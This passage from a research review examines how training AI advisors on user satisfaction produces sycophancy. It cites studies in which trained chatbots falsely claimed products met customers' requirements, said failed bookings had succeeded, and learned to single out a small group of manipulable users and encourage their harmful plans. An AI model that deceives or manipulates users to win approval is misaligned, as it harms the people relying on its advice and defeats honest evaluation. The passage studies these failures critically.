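| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

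People who received sycophantic advice felt more certain they were right and were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also rated the advice more highly, trusted its source more and were more likely to want to use it again. In the second experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

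The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less so. Nobody established who had been right in the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, so some participants may have had good reason to feel sure. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of bad advice, because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

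These ratings suggest what a reward model would learn from satisfaction. A rough calculation from the confidence interval puts the gap in quality ratings in the live chat at a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other chatbot about 59 times in 100. That is almost the same as the 60 in 100 in the invented example, where strong optimisation raised agreement from 20% to 94%.

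Feeling more "in the right" would probably also lower people's decisional conflict scores, though Cheng and colleagues did not measure them. Training an advisor on a reward that combines satisfaction with low decisional conflict might then reinforce flattery through both measures.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

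OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

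OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that informed the launch decision tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI would have had to hold the update back on their impressions alone, and it chose to release it based on the users' response.

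The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't establish how much the thumbs votes contributed. It does show why a trial with users can miss sycophancy. OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users like being agreed with, sycophancy raises these measures along with the reward. A developer who trained an advisor on satisfaction and then tested it with a satisfaction survey would have the same problem.

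OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. The company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

### Measurements from 2026

The most relevant figures for personal advice come from real conversations with Claude. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked for personal guidance. It then used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships,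 38% of those about spirituality and 18% of those in which the user pushed back.

Anthropic then created training data aimed at this problem. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other kinds of guidance. This is good evidence that training doesn't have to produce sycophancy, although Anthropic was grading its own models.

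Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models from several developers on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

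This is awkward for decision support, because an advisor usually has to learn about someone to help them work out what matters to them. The models also agreed most with people who seemed least open to disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% for these users and 14% for the most open ones. Someone who has already settled on a bad plan is therefore less likely to hear an objection.

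All 14 models predate July 2026, and no shared sycophancy test seems to cover later ones. In its system card (safety test report) for Claude Sonnet 5, from around the end of June, Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6. For later models, the company's summaries of its safeguards tests give only a broad picture across areas that include user wellbeing, misuse and bias. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5, from July, comparable to Opus 4.8, and its results for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, were mixed compared with Mythos 5. An advisor could do well on these tests and still endorse too many plans.

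### Kindness and needless disagreement

An advisor can be both warm and honest. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the reply endorsed people's actions affected how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but the style had no significant effect on either. Sycophantic replies earned more moral trust, meaning belief in the advisor's integrity. The warm style narrowed this gap, though the result was only just significant. An advisor that loses trust by disagreeing may therefore be able to regain some of it by disagreeing kindly.

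Warmth might also help people take in hard information. A man who has just learned he has cancer may listen better to an explanation of side effects if the advisor first acknowledges his fear. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, and the promise of support in the consultation videos described earlier had mixed effects.

Warmth and agreement are harder to separate in training. Ye and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. A developer who rewards kindness would need to check separately that the model still corrects users' mistakes.

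Training against sycophancy can also go too far. In the tests on Sonnet 5, sycophancy fell, but "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for those that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Measures of sycophancy can miss this. The rate that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report counts only undue agreement, so a model that objected to everything would score perfectly. If someone has thought carefully and chosen job B because they value their free time, an advisor that keeps arguing for job A could make them doubt a good decision.

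Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement only when the user is wrong, by subtracting a fixed amount from the reply's reward. They prove that the right amount stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement.

For personal choices, penalizing an advisor for agreeing with false beliefs also requires someone to decide which beliefs are false. Someone can check a claim about job A's pension or the risk of leakage after surgery, but a man's preference for radiotherapy because he dreads leakage more than bowel problems is neither true nor false. Penalizing the advisor for agreeing with him would teach it to argue with his values.

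## What happened when models were trained on users' ratings of advice?

Three teams have trained models on users' ratings and then checked what else changed in the advice. Two simulated the users with language models, and the third, at Meta, used reactions from real people. No team rewarded a model for concordance or low decisional conflict.

### Shopping advice with a known right answer

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a virtual shop where a customer wants a product, such as a television, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shop offers three televisions, each with a price and eight other features. Only the chatbot can see these features, some of which the shop lists as unspecified, so the customer has to ask about them.

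The customer was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. It consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train each of two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the shops straight after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, it compared them after finding out whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

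The shop also gave the researchers something that a study of personal decisions usually lacks, a measure of how good each choice really was. They called it true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer bought nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item failed the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a qualifying item}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it met the requirement} \end{cases}$$

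In one test conversation, the shop had two 8K televisions, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third at $1,010 with no resolution listed. Buying the cheaper 8K set gives a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the set at $1,438.

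As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since only a failed purchase counts below zero, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the one feature they needed, and they would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead gave an average rating of 0.41 and an average utility of 0.18.

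Those figures come from online training, which scores the chatbot's new replies as it learns. When Liang and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed set of comparisons instead, immediate feedback lowered utility less, to −0.51. They also tried restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and again immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

### The test with 200 people

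Simulated customers might be easier to fool than real ones, so the researchers also recruited 200 people online. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a version of Llama-3-8B trained on one of the two kinds of feedback, and decided whether to buy. The chatbot's answers were written in advance. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted returns as regret.

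| Feedback used in training | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer would normally see only the first column. The difference of 0.05 points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so a developer could not have distinguished the two chatbots using a satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen, whereas first ratings of the other chatbot did.

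These reactions from real people are the best evidence here that satisfaction can hide bad advice. But the participants were spending imaginary money on televisions they had been told to want, and they earned a flat $1.10, so a poor choice didn't reduce their pay.

In this experiment, a model supplied the training feedback in place of real people. To check how well it did this, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. This suggests the model is a reasonable substitute for typical customers, but ten majority votes show little about people who differ from the majority, who turn out to matter.

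### What the chatbot had learned

Training might cause a model to give false answers by confusing it about the facts, or by making it stop reporting facts it still knows. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same shop scenario to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers varied whether the information given to the chatbot about the cheapest item said it had the feature the customer wanted, said it lacked the feature, or didn't specify. They then recorded what the chatbot claimed.

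After training on immediate satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature in 67.9% of cases where the feature was absent, up from 11.8%, and in 84.5% of cases where it was unspecified, up from 20.9%. The researchers also asked the model the same question in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave each answer to estimate its internal belief. These estimates changed much less than the claims did, so the training seems mainly to have made what the model tells the customer depend less on what it represents as true. However, these probabilities are only a rough guide to what the model represents internally.

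The odds of a false claim rose about 21-fold where the facts were unspecified, and about 16-fold where the chatbot could read that the feature was absent. This is a bad sign for personal advice, which often depends on things nobody knows. A doctor can tell a man how many patients leak urine after prostate surgery, but not whether he will be one of them, and an advisor could offer him unfounded reassurance.

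### Why hindsight removes the reward for false hope

Liang and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of feedback with a short formal argument. Let $m$ be what the advisor says, $a(m)$ the choice the person then makes, $s$ the facts that decide how it turns out, and $U$ the resulting utility. A person who rates the advice immediately has to predict the outcome, using beliefs $b$ that the advisor has just influenced. In simplified notation, the value they see in the advice is

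$$V_{\text{immediate}}(m) = \sum_s b(s \mid m)\, U(a(m), s)$$

With hindsight, the outcome comes from the world, or from a model of the world with its own probabilities $P$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(m) = \sum_s P(s)\, U(a(m), s)$$

Under immediate feedback, the advisor's words can raise the reward by improving the user's choice or by making the same choice look better, which is why they appear twice in the first formula. They appear once in the second because, under hindsight feedback, they can raise the reward only by improving the choice.

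Suppose there is a 20% chance that the cheapest television has 8K resolution. Buying it gives a utility of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing gives 0. If the chatbot reports the odds honestly, the customer expects −0.6 from buying, so they buy nothing. If the chatbot says that the set has 8K, the customer buys it and expects a utility of 1. The lie therefore scores 1 on immediate feedback, against 0 for honesty, but with hindsight it scores −0.6 on average, which is worse than honesty.

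The outcomes can be simulated, and the researchers did this because letting people live with bad advice to collect ratings would be slow and unethical. If the simulator wrongly put the chance of 8K at 40%, the purchase would be worth −0.2 and training would still favour honesty. At 60%, the purchase would be worth 0.2 and training would favour bad advice. But the chatbot could not cause that error by talking to the customer, provided the simulator is never shown the conversation. In the experiments, using the small Llama-2-7B as its own simulator still gave a positive utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger model.

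A rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the rest of the future can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the best and worst possible rewards in one step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A television's resolution is obvious on the first evening. Some of the differences between surgery and radiotherapy in the prostate trial changed between year 7 and year 12, so a rating at either point would miss part of the outcome.

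Hindsight feedback doesn't guarantee full honesty either. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two such machines, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. The feedback didn't reveal that the cheaper machine had them too, because the customer learned only about the one they bought. Patients are in much the same position, since a man who has surgery never finds out how radiotherapy would have gone for him.

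### Users who can be swayed

The shop's customers all wanted accurate information. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in four settings.

- In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to use drugs, and liked replies that supported what they wanted to do.
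- In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book something like a flight, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight.
- In the advice setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their own opinions.

The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere. After a few rounds of training on votes, it encouraged users' harmful plans, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views.

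In those runs, every simulated user could be manipulated into rewarding bad behaviour, which is implausible, particularly in therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users reward sound advice and kept only a minority who could be manipulated. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the background information in each conversation and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the background did not describe these users as gullible.

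This result makes sense because an advisor that can tell users apart can treat the 2% differently without lowering its ratings from the other 98%. The training method could also give a rare harmful reply a large influence if it earned a very high score. According to a later description, each round sampled 160 conversations and trained on the ten that scored best and the ten that scored worst.

Averages hide this kind of harm. If 2% of people were susceptible, a study of 200 people would include about four of them, probably too few to notice. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models. They also found that adding safety data to the training and filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but left much of the problem in others and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

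The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves. They also acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who did the harmful thing then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The study does show that if a small group rewards bad advice and the model can recognise its members, ordinary training on votes can teach the model to find and exploit them.

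### Does a bigger model help?

Williams and colleagues saw similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) followed up in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half the users in each could be swayed, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

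Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and exploitation) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). The researchers made the advice setting more like therapy in stages to find out why two such similar settings gave opposite results. Telling the model it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only after they also removed differences in writing style that revealed which users wanted approval.

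They think larger models respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, and are also better at noticing an unspoken wish for approval. The professional role of an AI advisor for medical decisions might protect it somewhat. But people who already lean towards one treatment often show it in how they write, and a capable model could learn to use that.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models did not have to do harm to earn a high reward. Some larger models earned high ratings from susceptible therapy users with fairly safe replies, and asking the user a question raised the reward in both the therapy and advice settings. Safety training seems to explain much of this safer behavior, because two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models.

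These results also rest on simulated ratings, and they come from a different training method that only compares several replies to the same message. A second language model's estimates of user satisfaction matched the first model's poorly. This is a serious weakness in a study of what users reward, and fixing it requires real users.

### Love reactions from real users

Users of Meta's AI assistant can respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these reactions as a training reward. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They trained it on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts.

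The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The team adjusted for some differences in how people used the assistant, but the result is still a correlation, and people return to a chatbot for reasons other than good advice.

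The reward model predicted users' real behaviour well. Meta had already tested ten versions of its assistant on live users, none of them trained directly on Love reactions. Han and colleagues used the reward model to score each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the versions' live reaction rates.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of rewards. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight for predicted Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

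| Weight on Love | Live Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is relative and amounts to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 prompts, although with so many users the increase is clearly not due to chance. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' judgements, and the safety violations come from prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies.

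The reward model kept working under this pressure. Its average score rose by 18% and then 33% over the baseline, and live reactions rose too. But hearts are an incomplete measure of a good reply. People often give one as they say goodbye, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat and wished them a wonderful day. With the higher weight on Love, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

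Subtler changes included a more cheerful tone and, in the Love-trained models, about half as many follow-up questions at the end of replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The team also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so they expected it to be useful mainly for improving tone.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team, describes 15 versions of the company's social chatbots, which let users talk to invented characters. The team aimed to increase engagement, and most publicly released versions did. But the developers over-optimized version 12. Its replies won 70.7% of a reward model's comparisons with the previous version's replies on user prompts, while the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

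Nie and colleagues concluded that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They found that users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team links this bias to the GPT-4o episode. They still use predicted reactions to help choose training examples, which optimises for those reactions less strongly.

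Simulated users in the 2026 study rewarded questions, but in both Meta reports, training on real users' heart reactions made models ask questions less often. A developer who tested an advisor only on simulated users could therefore miss that training on real users' reactions can discourage it from asking people what matters to them.

### What carries over to concordance and decisional conflict

The studies differ in which part of the problem they can show.

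| Study | Source of the training ratings | Independent check on the advice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated shoppers | Whether the product met the requirement, including with 200 real people | Fixed wants and simple facts |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users, some open to manipulation | A language model's judgement of harm | Unknown share of such users in reality |
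| Han and colleagues | Real users' hearts | Helpfulness and safety scores | No measure of anyone's decisions |

The most direct inference is to decisional conflict. People would normally fill in the Decisional Conflict Scale at about the same point as the shoppers gave their first rating, before they know how the choice will turn out. A shopper who has just heard that the cheapest television has 8K resolution could sincerely agree with "I know the benefits of each option" and "I feel sure about what to choose". The honest chatbot's customer, who has to weigh an unknown resolution against a higher price, might agree less strongly. Rewarding low conflict could therefore favour false claims for the same reason that rewarding immediate satisfaction did. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that feedback collected during an interaction favours immediate approval and may miss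 how people's judgements change later.

The scale might do somewhat better than a single rating, because its separate questions about risks and pressure from others could prompt people to notice an omission. No one has tested this. The Meta results suggest that an advisor might also learn to end conversations too early. A person deciding between surgery and radiotherapy may feel more settled after a warm summary than after another question about how they would cope with leakage.

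The shopping experiment is more encouraging for concordance than it first appears. True utility is close to a concordance score because it compares what customers said they needed with what they bought, though it also accounts for price. A chatbot trained to raise true utility would have had to find people the right product. But the researchers assigned each customer's requirement and checked it against the product's real features. If they had relied on customers' beliefs about their purchases, the false claim about 8K would have counted as a match.

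We can't assume the effects would be the same size in advisors trained on decision-support scores. Most of the models were small by the standards of 2026, and the follow-up on model size gives no simple rule for extrapolating to larger ones. The decisions can also differ in kind. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a plain fact, but the man with prostate cancer has to weigh probabilities. In a decision like his, an advisor has fewer plain facts to lie about and more room to choose what to emphasise, and a judge would find selective emphasis harder to detect than a lie.

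The hindsight argument also depends on the person's preferences staying the same. If they do, the argument shows that an advisor gains nothing by misleading the person about how a choice will turn out. But an advisor that persuaded a customer they had never really needed 8K could sell them the cheaper television and get a good rating both that evening and a year later.

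## Do people approve of real AI advice that displaces their own judgement?

Meta's experiments recorded what real users liked, but not how the advice affected their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closest to recording both. They searched for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might have displaced the user's own judgement, then checked how users had rated such conversations. They did not train a model on the ratings, so the study can show what such training would reward but not what a model would learn.

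Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the source of the sycophancy rates given earlier, found that 27% of requests for guidance were about health, 26% about careers and 12% about relationships.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues say an interaction disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might give them a false idea of which other roles would suit them. It might lead them to put titles or pay above the creative fulfilment they really care about. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

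The researchers define values as principles that guide a person across many situations. A transcript rarely shows these, or what the person did next, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their illness. The doctor could easily override the patient's judgement, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

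A conversation could distort a user's beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a doubtful claim or presented a guess about someone's motives as fact. It could distort value judgements if the user asked Claude to settle moral questions, such as whether they were a good person. It could distort actions if the user left value-laden decisions, or the wording of personal messages, largely to Claude. The potential for each kind of distortion was rated on a four-level scale from none to severe.

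The researchers counted harm as realised only when the conversation itself showed a sign of it. For example, a user might report acting on a false belief, or say of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me".

### How often it happens

The main sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233.

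| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs of realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Realised harm to actions can be more common than severe potential for such harm because the researchers also looked for realised harm in moderate cases. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development.

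In many of the relationship conversations, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave a verdict, sometimes adding that the user should leave. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this and seldom objected. Some users who sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives regretted it immediately.

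The rates for severe cases are uncertain because a model, Opus, labelled the conversations. To check its labels, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable, but severe cases are so rare that 50 conversations are too few to show how often Opus wrongly labels a conversation as severe. If it wrongly found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, about two-thirds of the reported cases would be false positives.

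Other errors lead to undercounting. The initial filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have flagged as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues also think their figures for realised harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

### What users gave a thumbs-up

To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample, 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table shows how the flagged conversations compared with that average.

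| What Claude might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

One interpretation is that people like AI advice that displaces their own judgement when they get it, but dislike it once they see the consequences, unless they have adopted a false belief without realising it is false.

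The right-hand column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the signs of realised harm are often themselves expressions of approval or disapproval. The study identified people who had adopted a false belief partly by remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and people who say that tend to give a thumbs-up. It identified actions that went against a person's values partly by expressions of regret, which tend to come with a thumbs-down. If someone sent a message that misrepresented them and was pleased with the reply, the study would probably not have counted it as harm.

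The result for realised harm to value judgements is the least reliable. The researchers found no such cases in the main sample, and they couldn't find a genuine example to test the classifier on while developing it.

The left-hand column doesn't have this problem, but timing may account for part of the difference. The thumbs-up rate rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, their average thumbs-up rate would be about 80.7% even if users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month. Timing could explain a gap of about one point, but not a much larger one.

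The topics people discussed are a less likely explanation, since the pattern was consistent across domains. Tone is harder to rule out, because a reply that confirms someone's suspicions may also be warmer than average, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated an equally warm reply that questioned those suspicions.

Users also choose whether to leave a rating, and may do so mainly when a conversation goes very well or very badly, so the ratings can't show what Claude's users in general approve of. This bias matters less for predicting the effects of training on thumbs votes, because the reward would also come only from users who choose to vote.

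### What training on these ratings would reward

A reward model trained to predict these votes could learn to give higher scores to replies that settle a moral question for the user or confirm a suspicion. Regret would lower the reward only if the user came back to the conversation and gave it a thumbs-down. Someone who sends an ill-judged message to an ex may do that within the hour, but a user who takes job A because Claude told them to may need months to find out it was a mistake, and by then they are unlikely to look for the old conversation.

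Waiting for hindsight feedback, as in the shopping experiment, would help with some of these cases, but less with false beliefs about other people. If Claude wrongly persuades someone that their partner is manipulative, they may end the relationship and never learn that the belief was false. They might rate the advice as highly a year later as they did at the time.

Developers can also use a broader reward, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether one would discourage disempowering replies. They used a preference model, another name for a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with the user asking for something like a verdict or a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. For each of these, the preference model picked the best of up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

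Letting the preference model pick from more replies did not much change the share of its picks that were disempowering. The researchers compared it with a simulated model that always picked a non-disempowering reply when one was available, and found that the preference model often passed over such replies. It was less biased toward disempowering replies than the thumbs votes might suggest, but it would not have corrected the problem.

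In one example, a user drafted a message to a roommate about late payments, then began to doubt whether to send it. One reply told them to send it and scored 1.03. The other made much the same case for speaking up but ended by asking what they feared the roommate might do, and scored 0.63. If these scores work like the rewards in the formula given earlier, the model predicts that people would prefer the first reply about 60% of the time. Training an advisor on such scores would encourage it to skip the question, though the question may be the most useful part of the reply for an unsure user.

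Other examples are less worrying. In one, a tired user who has a report to finish and hasn't eaten by 1 pm asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat first. The one that gives orders scored 0.84, while the one that adds that the user knows their own body and work best scored −0.14. Few people would feel that being told to have lunch takes away their autonomy. The researchers also found that their grader was noisy. It sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase like "you know best", so the test may partly measure politeness.

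### Do people act on the advice?

Approval of AI advice matters more if people also act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether people follow such advice in a randomised trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone was warned to treat the advice with caution.

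Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake, and more than 60% said they had followed advice even when a model judged its stakes to be high or very high.

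People may follow advice because they agree with it, so following it doesn't have to mean giving up their own judgement. Some would have done the same thing without the advice. But participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot was not just repeating their existing plans.

The advice did not make people measurably happier than a chat about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). The hobby chats seem to have cheered people up for a while, which may explain the early gap. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether talking to the chatbot was better than doing nothing.

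People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale of how much better it made them feel. The gap was just as large in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A developer who surveyed only people who followed an advisor's suggestions would therefore get favorable ratings even if the advice had contributed little.

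These findings all rely on what people reported about themselves after a single conversation. A filter also replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, though only 22 participants would otherwise have received one. Well-being after three weeks also doesn't show whether someone decided well. A person who leaves a secure job for one that suits them better may be more anxious for a while. The trial did not check whether people's choices fitted their values.

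### When handing over a decision is reasonable

A more charitable explanation for the high ratings is that people sometimes want someone else to decide and have good reason to. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results could reflect a real wish to defer, and do not count deference as harmful in itself. Their measures of potential for value judgements and actions depend heavily on what the user asks for, so they will include many people who deferred knowingly.

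The advice may also be better than the alternatives. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' replies above the most upvoted replies on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Anthropic reports that some users turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Refusing to give these users a clear answer could do more harm than giving one.

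Reasonable deference is a poor explanation for the ratings of conversations that could distort beliefs, because someone who asks whether their partner is lying presumably wants the truth. It also justifies some kinds of delegation better than others. The man with prostate cancer can reasonably trust an advisor on how often surgery causes leakage, if its figures are good. He might also ask it to choose for him, and the choice can still reflect his values if the advisor first asks how much he would mind leakage or bowel problems. An advisor that confidently recommends surgery without asking has to make that value judgement for him. He might be equally relieved in both cases, so the developer could not tell from a thumbs-up whether the advisor had asked.

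## When is changing someone's values help, and when is it manipulation?

The man with prostate cancer may not know how much he would mind leaking urine, because he has never had to compare it with bowel trouble. A good conversation with an advisor would help him form a view. Decision support can therefore change what people say they value, but so can manipulation, which makes it hard to say which values a concordance score should use.

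### Preferences that people build as they go

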